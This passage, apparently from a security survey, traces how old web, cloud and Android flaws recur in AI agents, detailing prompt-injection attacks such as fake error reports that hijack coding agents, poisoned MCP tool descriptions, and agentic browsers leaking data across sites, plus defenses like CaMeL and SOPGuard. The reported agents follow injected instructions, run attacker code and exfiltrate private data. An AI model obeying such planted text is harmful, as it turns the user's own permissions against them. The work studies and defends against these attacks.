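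Willison was similarly pessimistic about agentic browser extensions. In August 2025 he wrote that he expected the whole idea to be "fatally flawed," as he recalled two days later in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025). A year later the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on Claude's extension that needed only one prepared email and a request to summarize the inbox. The attack exposed the mailbox's contents and shared the victim's Google Drive with the attacker. According to Notebookcheck, it worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

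Other researchers accept that the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and try to enforce one from outside it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to do this, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model sees only the user's request and writes out the steps. The second reads outside content but has no tools and can only return pieces of information. The program carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

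Suppose Ana uses such a system to answer the supplier who wants a meeting. The first model uses only her request to plan the steps: read the email, find the proposed dates, compare them with her calendar and reply with the free times. The second model reads the email and returns the dates. A hidden instruction in the email to list all of Ana's appointments can't add a step to the plan, much as text that fills a slot in a parameterized query can't add a SQL command.

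This protection lowered the share of tasks completed in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, from 84 percent without the defense to 77 percent with CaMeL's guarantees in place. CaMeL also depends on knowing the steps in advance. If Ana tells the agent to do whatever the supplier asks, the steps depend on the supplier's email, and a plan made beforehand can't specify which of the supplier's requests she would have approved.

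The NCSC and CaMeL's designers both recommended controls outside the model, so they disagree less than they first appear to. The comparison with SQL injection seems to hold well for routine tasks with predictable steps, where developers can borrow the web's solution with moderate tradeoffs. The NCSC's argument is much stronger for the open-ended tasks that make agents attractive. Parameterized queries succeeded partly because website developers rarely needed visitors to write their own commands.

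Neither kind of separation protects against false data. A parameterized query will store a wrong delivery address just as it would a correct one. If the supplier's email gives a false bank account number and Ana's agent saves it, the agent could later send a payment to a criminal without following any hidden instruction. A defense against false data has to check whether a claim is true, or at least who made it.

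### What the mechanism predicts

In early 2023, someone who knew the history of web injection could have predicted that each new source of text for an agent would also become a way to attack it. That prediction would have covered shared documents, tool descriptions and calendar invitations before agents could read any of them. Stored cross-site scripting and CERT's example of the altered cookie would have suggested that attackers would use an agent's memory as soon as it had one. In 2000, web designers guarded message boards but trusted a visitor's own input. This suggested that agent designers would be careless with text that appears to come from the user, or from a tool the user has installed, and that such text deserved particular suspicion.

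Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to predict when attacks will start. The mass attacks on databases came about ten years after Forristal's discovery, but criminals used cross-site scripting before CERT warned about it, and researchers attacked ChatGPT's connectors while the connectors were still in beta. It isn't enough to rank the targets either, because nearly every agent interface brings in outside text. And an observer who watched only for hostile text would have missed Manifold's forged click.

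OpenAI's new field for connector instructions is a current test of such a prediction. Its design alone shows that the developer of a malicious connector could use it to influence an agent during unrelated tasks. By the end of June, 283 connectors were using the field, which shows how quickly developers adopted it but not how soon an attacker will find it worth the effort.

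## Borrowed authority on phones, in the cloud and in agents

A hidden instruction in an email does little harm unless the agent that reads it can do something the sender can't. Attackers and researchers have also borrowed the authority of phone apps and cloud servers, with no language model involved. One user did the same with Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy.

Three features of an interface make this easier. A program with standing permissions holds its authority all the time instead of receiving it for one task, so an outsider can use that authority whenever they can make a request. A program that accepts messages from anyone gives outsiders a way to make that request. A service that trusts requests by network location accepts whatever comes from the same machine or internal network, so an outsider only has to get some program there to pass a request on.

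### Phone apps that act for other apps

On older desktop systems, a program could usually do anything its user could do. Android instead gave each app its own permissions, and in early versions the user approved them all when installing the app. Apps can send each other messages, so an app without permission to send texts can request that an app with permission send one. If the second app does so without involving the user, the first has gained a permission the user never gave it.

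In 2011, Felt, Wang and colleagues described this problem in *Permission Re-Delegation* as a special case of the confused deputy and measured how common it was. They examined the manifests of 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. A manifest lists an app's permissions and the components that other apps may contact. The researchers counted an app as at risk if it held sensitive permissions and left open a component that could run in the background, where the user might not notice it. That was true of 320 apps, or 37 percent.

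Those apps met the conditions for the flaw, but many may have been safe. To find actual vulnerabilities, the researchers examined the 11 at-risk apps among the 16 that came with the phone. Their tool traced paths through each app's code from an open component to a function that requires a permission, and they built test attacks to see which paths an attacker could use. They found 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. The tool couldn't follow every kind of path, so the real number was probably higher.

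The Settings app had one of the simplest flaws. When a user pressed the button for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking, the visible part of the app sent a message to a background component, which made the change. That component accepted the same message from any app on the phone. The Android team later confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

An app can protect itself by checking who sent a message, but in a random sample of 50 apps with open components, Felt and colleagues found only one that used such a check to protect a background component. They thought developers had little reason to add the check, since the app that lends its permission suffers no harm itself.

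In the same year, Grace, Zhou and colleagues examined the preinstalled apps on eight phones from HTC, Motorola, Samsung and Google (*Detecting Capability Leaks in Android-based Smartphones*). By "capability" they meant a permission, not the kind of token Hardy had proposed. Preinstalled apps are especially useful to an attacker because they can hold permissions that Android never grants to downloaded apps.

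Their tool searched for routes from an unguarded entry point to any of 13 sensitive permissions, then discarded routes the program could never take. Eleven of the 13 permissions leaked, and at least one phone leaked eight. A downloaded app that had requested no permissions could use the leaks to erase the user's data, send texts to premium-rate numbers, record conversations or find the user's location.

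All eleven are what Grace and colleagues called explicit leaks, in which one app exploits another's open entry point. They also looked for implicit leaks, which arise because apps signed by the same developer can share an identity and so pool their permissions. An implicit leak misleads the user about what an app can do, but it isn't a confused-deputy problem because nobody has tricked a program into acting.

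Google and Motorola confirmed the flaws in their phones, but the researchers had difficulty reporting flaws to HTC and Samsung. A user's protection therefore depended partly on which company made the phone.

To avoid relying on each developer for defense, Felt and colleagues changed Android so that an app loses permissions when it receives a message from an app that has fewer. This stopped every attack they had built, although some apps might have to request extra permissions to keep working. Under the same rule, Ana's agent would lose her permissions when it read the supplier's email, so it could no longer check her calendar or send the reply.

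### Cloud servers that fetch addresses for strangers

Many web servers fetch an address that a visitor supplies, for example to show a preview of a link. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address that only the server can reach, and the server fetches it for them. The attacker borrows the server's place in the network, much as an attacker using cross-site request forgery borrows the login in a visitor's browser.

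In Amazon's cloud, an unusually valuable address of this kind belonged to the metadata service, which gives each rented virtual machine information about itself. In June 2012 Amazon began using the service to supply temporary credentials, so that a program on the machine could reach the customer's stored data. This was an improvement because developers no longer had to keep permanent keys on the machine. But the service gave the credentials to any program on the machine that requested them. A server that fetched addresses for strangers had been a modest risk, and it became a serious one once it could obtain these credentials. Hardy's compiler had similarly become dangerous only when staff gave it a new permission.

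The best-known theft of this kind took place at Capital One, a US bank that stored customer data in Amazon's cloud. According to the FBI's criminal complaint of July 2019, a misconfigured firewall let the attacker's commands reach one of the bank's servers. One command obtained credentials for a role that, judging by its name, belonged to a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The attacker used that role to list the bank's storage folders and copy data from some of them. Capital One said the access occurred on March 22 and 23, 2019, and affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

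In an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Amazon said it believed the attacker had gotten through the firewall and then used SSRF, a term the FBI didn't use. Amazon also said the bank had probably given the role broader permissions than it intended. Capital One had told the FBI that the role did not normally list storage folders. If the bank had removed the permissions that the role never used, the same flaw would have exposed far less.

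The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It faulted the bank for failing to set up effective risk assessment before it moved major systems to the cloud.

Amazon released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019. It requires a program to get a session token through a particular type of request, then include the token whenever it asks for information. An attacker using SSRF can often choose only the address that the server fetches, so they usually can't complete the exchange. Google's and Microsoft's clouds already required a special header on metadata requests, which blocks many of the same attacks.

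But Amazon left the old version switched on, and customers had to disable it themselves. In 2024 it began to release new machine types that accept only the second version by default. The Capital One breach came six years and nine months after the first credentials, and customers waited about five more years for a safe default. Criminals may well have stolen credentials this way before 2019 without it being made public, so six years and nine months is an upper limit on the delay to exploitation.

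### Developer tools that trust their own machine

A browsing agent can give an outsider the same kind of access to a developer's computer. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed an attack it named AutoJack on AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for prototyping agents. Once an agent on the developer's machine opened a hostile web page, the page could run any program on that machine.

AutoGen Studio included a local service that could start MCP servers. The service accepted connections only from localhost, the name a computer uses for itself, which normally keeps out a hostile page in the developer's own browser. According to Microsoft, a page that an agent opens on the same machine counts as local and passes that check. AutoGen Studio's login system also didn't check connections to the service, because its designers expected the service to do so, but it never did. The service started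 any program named in a request, even one unrelated to MCP.

Microsoft tested AutoJack with an agent that summarizes web pages. The agent only had to open the address the user gave it, and the page's script then carried out the attack. An attacker could use prompt injection to steer an agent to the page, but an ordinary link works just as well. The attack would therefore succeed even against a model that never followed hidden instructions.

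Microsoft reported no exploitation in the wild and said the flawed code had never been in a release on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The Hacker News (2026) found the code there in two pre-release versions, which developers get only if they request them. Few people were probably at risk, but anyone relying on Microsoft's post alone to identify the affected versions would have missed both.

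Two CVE entries from the previous summer describe similar flaws in other MCP tools. NIST's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) covers MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. Tenable, one of the flaw's discoverers, reported that the tool had over 38,000 downloads a week. MCP Inspector launches commands through a proxy that didn't check where its requests came from, so an outsider who could reach the proxy could run programs on the developer's machine. The entry, published on June 13, 2025, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

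The other tool, mcp-remote, lets AI applications that can only handle local MCP servers connect to remote ones, as SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* explains. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) rates its flaw 9.6. When a user connected to a malicious server, the server could reply with a specially made web address that caused mcp-remote to run a command on the user's computer. This flaw is closer to SQL injection than to Hardy's problem, because mcp-remote treated part of an outsider's data as a command.

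MITRE published the mcp-remote entry on July 9, 2025, seven and a half months after Anthropic released MCP. The entry for MCP Inspector had appeared about a month earlier. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on the day the mcp-remote entry appeared, but that is little evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

Microsoft assigned AutoJack's three weaknesses to existing CWE types: missing origin validation in WebSockets (lasting connections between a browser and a server), missing authentication for a critical function, and operating-system command injection. The CVE entry for MCP Inspector lists missing authentication, and the one for mcp-remote lists command injection, so two of the three weaknesses had been publicly recorded in MCP tools about a year earlier. A developer reviewing AutoGen Studio in late 2025 would have had good reason to test for both.

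### Coding agents that trust an error report

Unlike AutoJack, agentjacking depends on the model's cooperation. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026) describes how an outsider could get a coding agent to run their code by reporting a fake error.

Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites and apps, accepts reports from anyone who has a site's public key. The key is visible in the site's code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The attacker sends Sentry a report containing an instruction formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent retrieves the report through MCP and may follow the instruction with the developer's permissions. The attacker never directly accesses the developer's systems, and each program does only what its owner has authorized.

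Tenet tested the attack on several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and it succeeded 85 percent of the time. Muncaster (2026) reported in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that agents ran the code even when the researchers had told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with usable public keys. That figure overstates the number at risk, because an organization is vulnerable only if one of its developers connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands.

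Tenet notified Sentry on June 3, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible," according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. It added a filter for one string instead. Sentry had a point, since it can't require a secret from every visitor's browser without losing many of the reports its customers want. The makers of coding agents are better placed to limit the damage, for instance by requiring approval before an agent runs code it found in an error report. As with the Android apps, the company whose product passes the request along bears little of the harm.

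In August Tenet described a version with two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, reads error reports and suggests fixes. SecurityWeek reported that Seer could pass an attacker's fake fix to a coding agent as its own suggestion, and that the coding agent ran the code because it treated Seer as a trusted source. Nothing indicated to the coding agent that a stranger had written the fix. In 2011 Felt and colleagues addressed such chains on Android with a modified system that refused any request influenced by an app that lacked the necessary permission. A comparable rule for agents would require Seer's suggestions to include a record of who wrote the text they were based on.

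### Whether any of these classes is new

None of the four agent findings is a new class if the classes are defined by cause.

| Finding | Program that acts for the outsider | Cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, 2025 | Proxy that launches commands | Missing authentication | Known flaw in new software |
| mcp-remote, 2025 | Connector to distant servers | Command injection | Known flaw in new software |
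| AutoJack, 2026 | Browsing agent and AutoGen Studio | Trust in local connections, missing authentication, command injection | Known flaws in new software, with a new way in |
| Agentjacking, 2026 | Coding agent | Indirect prompt injection | Known class on a new route |

Tenet called agentjacking a "new class of attack," but wrote in the same post that "the innovation is not a novel exploit" and stressed how easily and widely the attack works. The second description seems right, because Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection more than three years earlier, and an error report is another document that outsiders can write.

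Whether the older cases count as new classes depends, as it did for CSRF, on how broadly one defines the cause. Permission re-delegation is Hardy's problem on a phone. SSRF also fits Hardy's description, but MITRE listed it as a separate weakness type before the Capital One breach. The separate entry is useful because developers can search their code for places where a server fetches an address. Even if the cause is defined narrowly enough to make SSRF its own class, agentjacking is still a form of prompt injection.

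An outsider can ask more of a coding agent than of the earlier programs. The open component in Android's Settings app could turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS on or off, so a reviewer could list everything another app might gain from it. An attacker who reaches a coding agent can ask in plain English for almost anything the developer can do, and a reviewer can shorten that list only by giving the agent fewer permissions.

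## Lost separation between websites, cloud customers and browser sessions

Isolation keeps parties that share a computer or program from reading each other's data. A web browser isolates a bank's page from an ad on the same screen, and a cloud provider isolates companies whose programs run on the same physical machine. A browser agent works for one user but reads pages from many sites, so it can carry data from one site to another even though the browser still isolates everything else.

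### How browsers came to separate websites

Netscape announced JavaScript in late 1995 with a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser and released the finished browser in March 1996, according to Cybercultural's *1996*. People soon found ways for a web page to spy on its visitors. *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, part of a programmer's handbook from the period, describes several. A page could open a tiny or invisible window listing the browser's stored files, work out from the list which sites the visitor had seen, and send the result to the page's owner. Another trick collected the email address of everyone who opened a page, and the handbook says someone had undoubtedly used it on the internet.

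At first Netscape blocked each leak separately. Version 2.0.1 fixed many of them and let users turn JavaScript off, but people found new leaks almost as soon as it came out. In version 2.0.2 Netscape instead applied a general rule that a script could not read the contents of a window from a different web server. This also stopped leaks that nobody had discovered yet, because the rule didn't depend on knowing how each leak worked. The notes Netscape (1996) distributed with that version have a file date of April 29.

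The rule became known as the same-origin policy. Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Two pages in different folders of a shop's site have the same origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the site do not. Netscape's *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x* dates the policy to Navigator 2.0 and treats the changes in the next two versions as fixes to its coverage. On either account, Netscape had adopted the general rule within about five months of announcing JavaScript.

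The policy restricts scripts but not people, so Ana can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. A page can also send a request to another site, which is why cross-site request forgery remained possible, but the page's scripts normally can't read the reply.

### Cloud customers on shared machines

Amazon opened EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, in August 2006. Several customers' virtual machines could share one physical computer, and software on that computer kept each from reading the others' memory.

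Three years later, *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as a chosen cloud customer. The researchers worked out how EC2's internal network addresses corresponded to the placement of machines, then rented virtual machines until one landed on the target's computer. This cost a few dollars and had about a 40 percent chance of success. Their virtual machine could not read the target's memory, but it could measure how the target's activity slowed down the shared hardware, an indirect leak called a side channel. They could use these measurements to estimate how busy a customer's website was and, in tests on their own equipment, to detect the timing of keystrokes.

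The leaked information was fairly crude, and researchers had already published side-channel attacks between programs on a single computer. But a company's programs had mostly shared computers with each other, and on Amazon's new service they could share one with the programs of anyone who had a credit card.

In August 2021, the security firm Wiz found a much more damaging failure, which it named ChaosDB, in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service. Microsoft had launched the service in May 2017 and added notebooks in 2019, which let customers run code to analyze their data. From a notebook in their own account, Wiz's researchers obtained keys to the databases of several thousand other customers. According to Wiz, the firewall rules meant to keep a notebook away from Microsoft's internal network ran inside the notebook's own environment, where the researchers gained administrator rights and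 removed the rules. Microsoft turned notebooks off within two days of Wiz's report and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

Wiz found the ChaosDB flaw about two years after Microsoft introduced notebooks in Cosmos DB, and six months after Microsoft switched them on for all customers in February 2021. Cosmos DB itself had launched four years and three months before the discovery, but the flaw could not have existed before the notebooks. The right starting date for EC2 is its launch, because its customers shared hardware from the beginning.

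Anyone who knew that EC2 customers shared processors could have predicted side channels between them. But nobody outside Microsoft could see where the notebook's firewall rules ran, so an outsider could have predicted only that some new feature might break the boundary between customers.

### What Trail of Bits found in browser agents

A browser with an agent still enforces the same-origin policy on scripts. But the agent reads pages much as the user does, and it can type what it read on one site into another. An attacker who can inject instructions into the agent therefore no longer needs a script that crosses the boundary between sites.

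Brave's security team demonstrated this in August 2025 on Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity had released the month before. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the team hid text in a web page. When the user asked Comet to summarize the page, it took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a more general account, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones, areas that should not exchange data without a check. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model, so anything sent to them leaves the user's control. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, and each is a separate zone with its own private data. The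 external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages and files.

Each tool that an agent can use moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorted the unwanted movements into four kinds of violation:

| Label | Data moves from | Data moves to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | The agent reads an attacker's page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origins | Chat context | The agent reads the user's private messages |
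| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context | External network | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

A single violation often does limited harm, and the serious attacks combine several. Injection alone got an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT also let the attacker extract what the user had said in the chat. When CTX_IN was added as well, the agent fetched private data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it to the attacker. The researchers also combined injection with REV_CTX_IN to make an agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

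Trail of Bits compared the false answer about Gagarin to cross-site scripting, an older web flaw, because an outsider's text changes what a trusted program displays. It called the theft from another site functionally identical to cross-site request forgery, another older flaw, because the agent's request carries the user's login cookies.

That second comparison understates the problem, because a page that forges a request can't read the reply, while an agent can read it and pass it on to the attacker. The agent's leak is closer to the leaks of early 1996, before Netscape stopped scripts from reading other sites' windows.

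Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it attacked because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish. So outsiders can't check which products had which flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers and named the products. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using the newest stable version of each browser. They built a set of test websites on separate domains and put the same questions to each agent by hand, covering what it reads, what it does on a page and what it remembers.

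Much of the study concerns iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, as ads often are. The same-origin policy keeps an ad in an iframe from reading the page around it. The tests showed what each agent did, but not always why. An agent that ignored an iframe might have had no access to it, or its model might have declined to use that access.

| Browser | Read iframes from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
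|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without agent mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
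| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows are the dangerous ones because they could both read another site's content and type it somewhere else. If an attacker's instructions reached one of them, only the model's resistance to prompt injection would keep the sites separate.

The researchers completed the attack only on Atlas in agent mode. In one version the outer page stole content from an iframe, and in the other the iframe stole content from the page around it. The second is more worrying because many sensitive sites don't let other pages embed them, while plenty of pages contain ads. If Ana's webmail displayed a hostile ad and she asked her agent to summarize the page, the agent could type the summary of her mail into a form inside the ad.

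Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them. They made only a limited effort to find one because they were studying the browsers' design. All three refused even in the basic test, where the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions, making the attack much easier than a real one.

Claude for Chrome had the most powerful access of the group. It could run its own JavaScript in any page, including in iframes from other sites. Both Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

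Comet also had a weakness that required no injection. When the researchers asked it near the end of the tests which animals a fictional Alice liked, it combined answers from many pages it had read earlier. A fake bank site could similarly leave a false phone number in an agent's history, and the agent might later give Ana that number as her bank's.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not replying, but the University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined and that only Anthropic and Firefox hadn't replied. The study's project page lists Firefox as both declining and not replying, so the university's version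 is probably correct.

A failed injection attempt is weak evidence that a browser is safe, though OpenAI's objection has some force because a vendor can reasonably prioritize attacks that work from beginning to end. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reported cross-site leaks from five agentic browsers, including Comet and Atlas. In the tests, the agent handled private data on one imitation website, such as a bank or an airline, and then did a harmless task on another that contained a hidden instruction. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet also leaked data with each of the three models tested.

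Leak rates varied widely with the page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the second page imitated a Google form, and in 12 of 30 when it imitated the code-sharing site GitHub. Because the researchers operated Atlas and Comet by hand, they ran each pairing of sites only three times per model, so the total is more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

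Trail of Bits recommended giving agents their own same-origin policy. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. If the list has one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it has two or more, the agent may contact none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Trail of Bits considers this approach flexible when well designed, but it would stop the agent from doing much of what people want it for. When Ana asks for a reply to the supplier, her agent opens her webmail, which puts one origin on the list. If her calendar has a different address, the agent can't open it and can't finish the task. The agent also couldn't compare prices at two shops. Web search brings in text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow it only while the list is empty.

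Wang and colleagues designed a less restrictive version called SOPGuard, which follows the data instead of the whole conversation. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads from a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent derives something new from that data, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of whatever went into it.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
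4. If any label differs, the browser stops and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

Under this system, Ana's agent could open both her mail and her calendar, but it would ask her before typing her free times into the reply because they came from another site.

The difficult step is deciding which site labels the agent's output should inherit. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used, because attaching the label of every site visited so far would cause an alarm on almost every action after the first site. With the two stronger models tested, the overlap between the model's labels and those chosen by people averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement.

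The researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and it reduced violations in their tests to zero. They found no measurable loss in completed tasks, and tasks took between 2 and 6 percent longer. But the protection still depends on a model to label its own output, and an attacker may try to make the model leave a label out. In ChaosDB, the firewall rules similarly ran inside the environment they were supposed to confine.

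SOPGuard also depends on Ana reading what she approves. Netscape had already tried something very similar, because the same-origin policy broke harmless scripts, such as a debugging tool on one site that examined pages on another. *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, from the same handbook, describes an experimental alternative in Navigator 3.0. Scripts could read other sites' data, but the browser labeled the data with the server it belonged to, passed the label on to anything derived from it, and asked the user before sending it elsewhere. Netscape left the feature off by default, partly because its interface wasn't ready, and users who turned it on spent a lot of time answering dialog boxes. According to the handbook, it would become standard in version 4.0, but Netscape disabled it in that version and relied on digitally signed scripts instead.

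SOPGuard may do better, because agents probably write to other sites less often than 1990s web pages triggered alarms. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people often ignore security warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

Even a perfect boundary between sites would not stop some attacks. Trail of Bits used a direct message on Instagram to make an agent collect a user's contacts and message snippets, which the agent could send out through Instagram's own chat without any data leaving the site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a cross-site attack in which text injected into one page led browser agents to approve access on a second site, although the user had only asked them to read something. SOPGuard would probably not detect this attack because it checks the text an agent types into a page, and clicking an approval button involves no typing.

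Google limits Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the user's task, an approach it calls Agent Origin Sets. This would let the agent do more than Trail of Bits' rule would. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it's unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

A strict rule seems justified for banks and medical portals, where users rarely need the agent to combine data with other sites. For ordinary errands, labels with occasional questions look like the better compromise. Browser makers have also recovered lost functions before. When they began running embedded pages in separate processes for safety, they had to rebuild the find-in-page command, and did so without letting those processes share data.

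### Whether the missing boundary made the attacks predictable

The design of browser agents made this class of attack predictable. The same-origin policy worked because only scripts and people moved data between websites, and the browser restricted the scripts. An agent is software that can move the same data without that restriction. Anyone who knew what the policy prevented could have listed the likely results: one site stealing another's data, and forged actions on sites where the user is logged in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner checked what browser agents could read and do, and identified three browsers as exposed before they had a working attack on any of them.

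This kind of prediction works best when a company removes a boundary deliberately and publicly, as Amazon did when it put unrelated customers on the same hardware. It works poorly for cases like ChaosDB, where Microsoft meant to keep the boundary but broke it by mistake.

These cases also don't give a reliable way to predict when an attack will appear. The delay from release to public demonstration was about three years for EC2 and about a month for Comet. The Comet attack was easier to develop because prompt injection was already well known and the attack needed only a web page with hidden text, whereas Ristenpart and colleagues first had to map Amazon's network.

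## Malicious add-ons, from app stores to agent tools

Outside developers make phones, browsers and agents more useful by writing add-ons for them, such as apps, browser extensions, MCP servers and skills. Few users can read an add-on's code, yet each add-on they install gains some of the authority of the phone, browser or agent it runs on. The author of a malicious add-on persuades the user to grant that authority directly, instead of having to trick a program the user trusts, as in a confused-deputy attack.

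Suppose Ana wants an add-on that helps her agent schedule meetings. Things can go wrong at five points:

- **Publication:** the store or registry may list a malicious add-on without checking it.
- **Choice:** Ana may pick it because its name resembles a product she knows.
- **Installation:** she may give it far more access than scheduling requires. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, explain that a tool running on the user's device inherits the agent's access to files, including its memory and saved passwords.
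- **Update:** the author may add malicious code after Ana has come to trust the add-on.
- **Use:** the agent decides when to call the tool and what data to pass to it, so Ana may never see the step that harms her.

Agents differ most from phones on the last point. A phone user opens an app herself, but an agent chooses among its installed tools by reading descriptions that the tools' developers wrote.

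### Android malware, 2010 to 2011

In *Dissecting Android Malware*, Zhou and Jiang (2012) collected 1,260 samples of malicious Android apps and sorted them into 49 families. The earliest family in the collection, FakePlayer, dates from August 2010, 22 months after the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. New families later appeared faster, with nine in July 2011 alone compared with five in all of 2010.

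In 1,083 of the samples, or 86 percent, the attacker had added malicious code to a legitimate app and republished it, relying on people who wanted the original to install it. Attackers repackaged paid apps, games and even a tool that Google had released to remove an earlier piece of malware. The other 177 samples were standalone apps, mostly spyware.

The collection also includes 85 samples that used what Zhou and Jiang call an update attack. The app contains only a component that fetches the harmful code at runtime, so a scan before installation may miss it. Some of these apps prompted the user to accept a new version, while others replaced parts of themselves without the user's approval. Four samples reached users through drive-by downloads, in which a web page or advertisement lures the user into installing an app. One advertisement led to a fake app store offering longer battery life.

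Although 86 percent of the samples were repackaged apps, only 25 of the 49 families used repackaging. Two groups of related malware, DroidKungFu and AnserverBot, supplied more than half of all samples. Counting families is better than counting samples for forecasting how many attackers will adopt a technique, because one group of attackers can upload hundreds of copies.

### Official and alternative stores

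For *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues collected 204,040 free apps in May and June 2011 from Google's official Android Market and four alternative stores. They found 32 malicious apps among the 153,002 from the official store (0.02 percent) and 179 among the 51,038 from the alternative stores, where rates ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 percent by store.

These rates are minimums because the researchers searched only for the behavior of ten known malware families and for two suspicious ways of loading code. They would have missed malware that did neither. They still found two previously unreported families, one of them in the official store. The stores removed those apps as soon as the researchers reported them.

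The official store's rate was at least ten times lower, but the study can't show how much of that was due to Google's policing. Attackers may have preferred the alternative stores for other reasons, such as users looking for free copies of paid apps. The rates also count listings rather than downloads, and one popular malicious app can harm more people than many rarely installed ones.

### Tool poisoning and tools that change after approval

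On April 1, 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed and named tool poisoning, in which an MCP tool's description contains instructions to the model. *MCP Security Notification* (Invariant Labs, 2025) explains that the model receives the whole description, while the user often sees only a simplified version. MCP's specification already included a warning to developers to treat tools with caution, but the applications Invariant examined handled descriptions less cautiously than that.

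Invariant tested the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent, with a tool described as adding two numbers. The agent read files containing the user's credentials and sent them to the tool's author. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show everything the agent was about to send.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected the agent to the malicious server and a trustworthy email server. The malicious tool's description made the agent use the email tool to send every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so removing a suspicious tool from a single task isn't enough if its description stays in the model's context.

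An attacker can also wait until the user has approved a server's harmless description and then replace it, which is called a "rug pull." Invariant Labs noted that people had already reported a similar problem with PyPI, where an author can upload a harmless package and change it later. Willison connected these attacks to the confused deputy problem.

Invariant recommended pinning, in which the application stores a fingerprint of each approved description and rejects the description if it changes. Pinning would stop a simple rug pull. But PromptArmor's tracking of connectors showed that honest developers also change their tools often, so users would get frequent requests for approval and would probably ignore them.

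Invariant published its warning about tool poisoning 127 days after Anthropic released MCP. Invariant described tool poisoning as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection, so this was the delay before a known attack class reached a new interface. ChatGPT's plugins had exposed models to descriptions written by outsiders in the same way since 2023.

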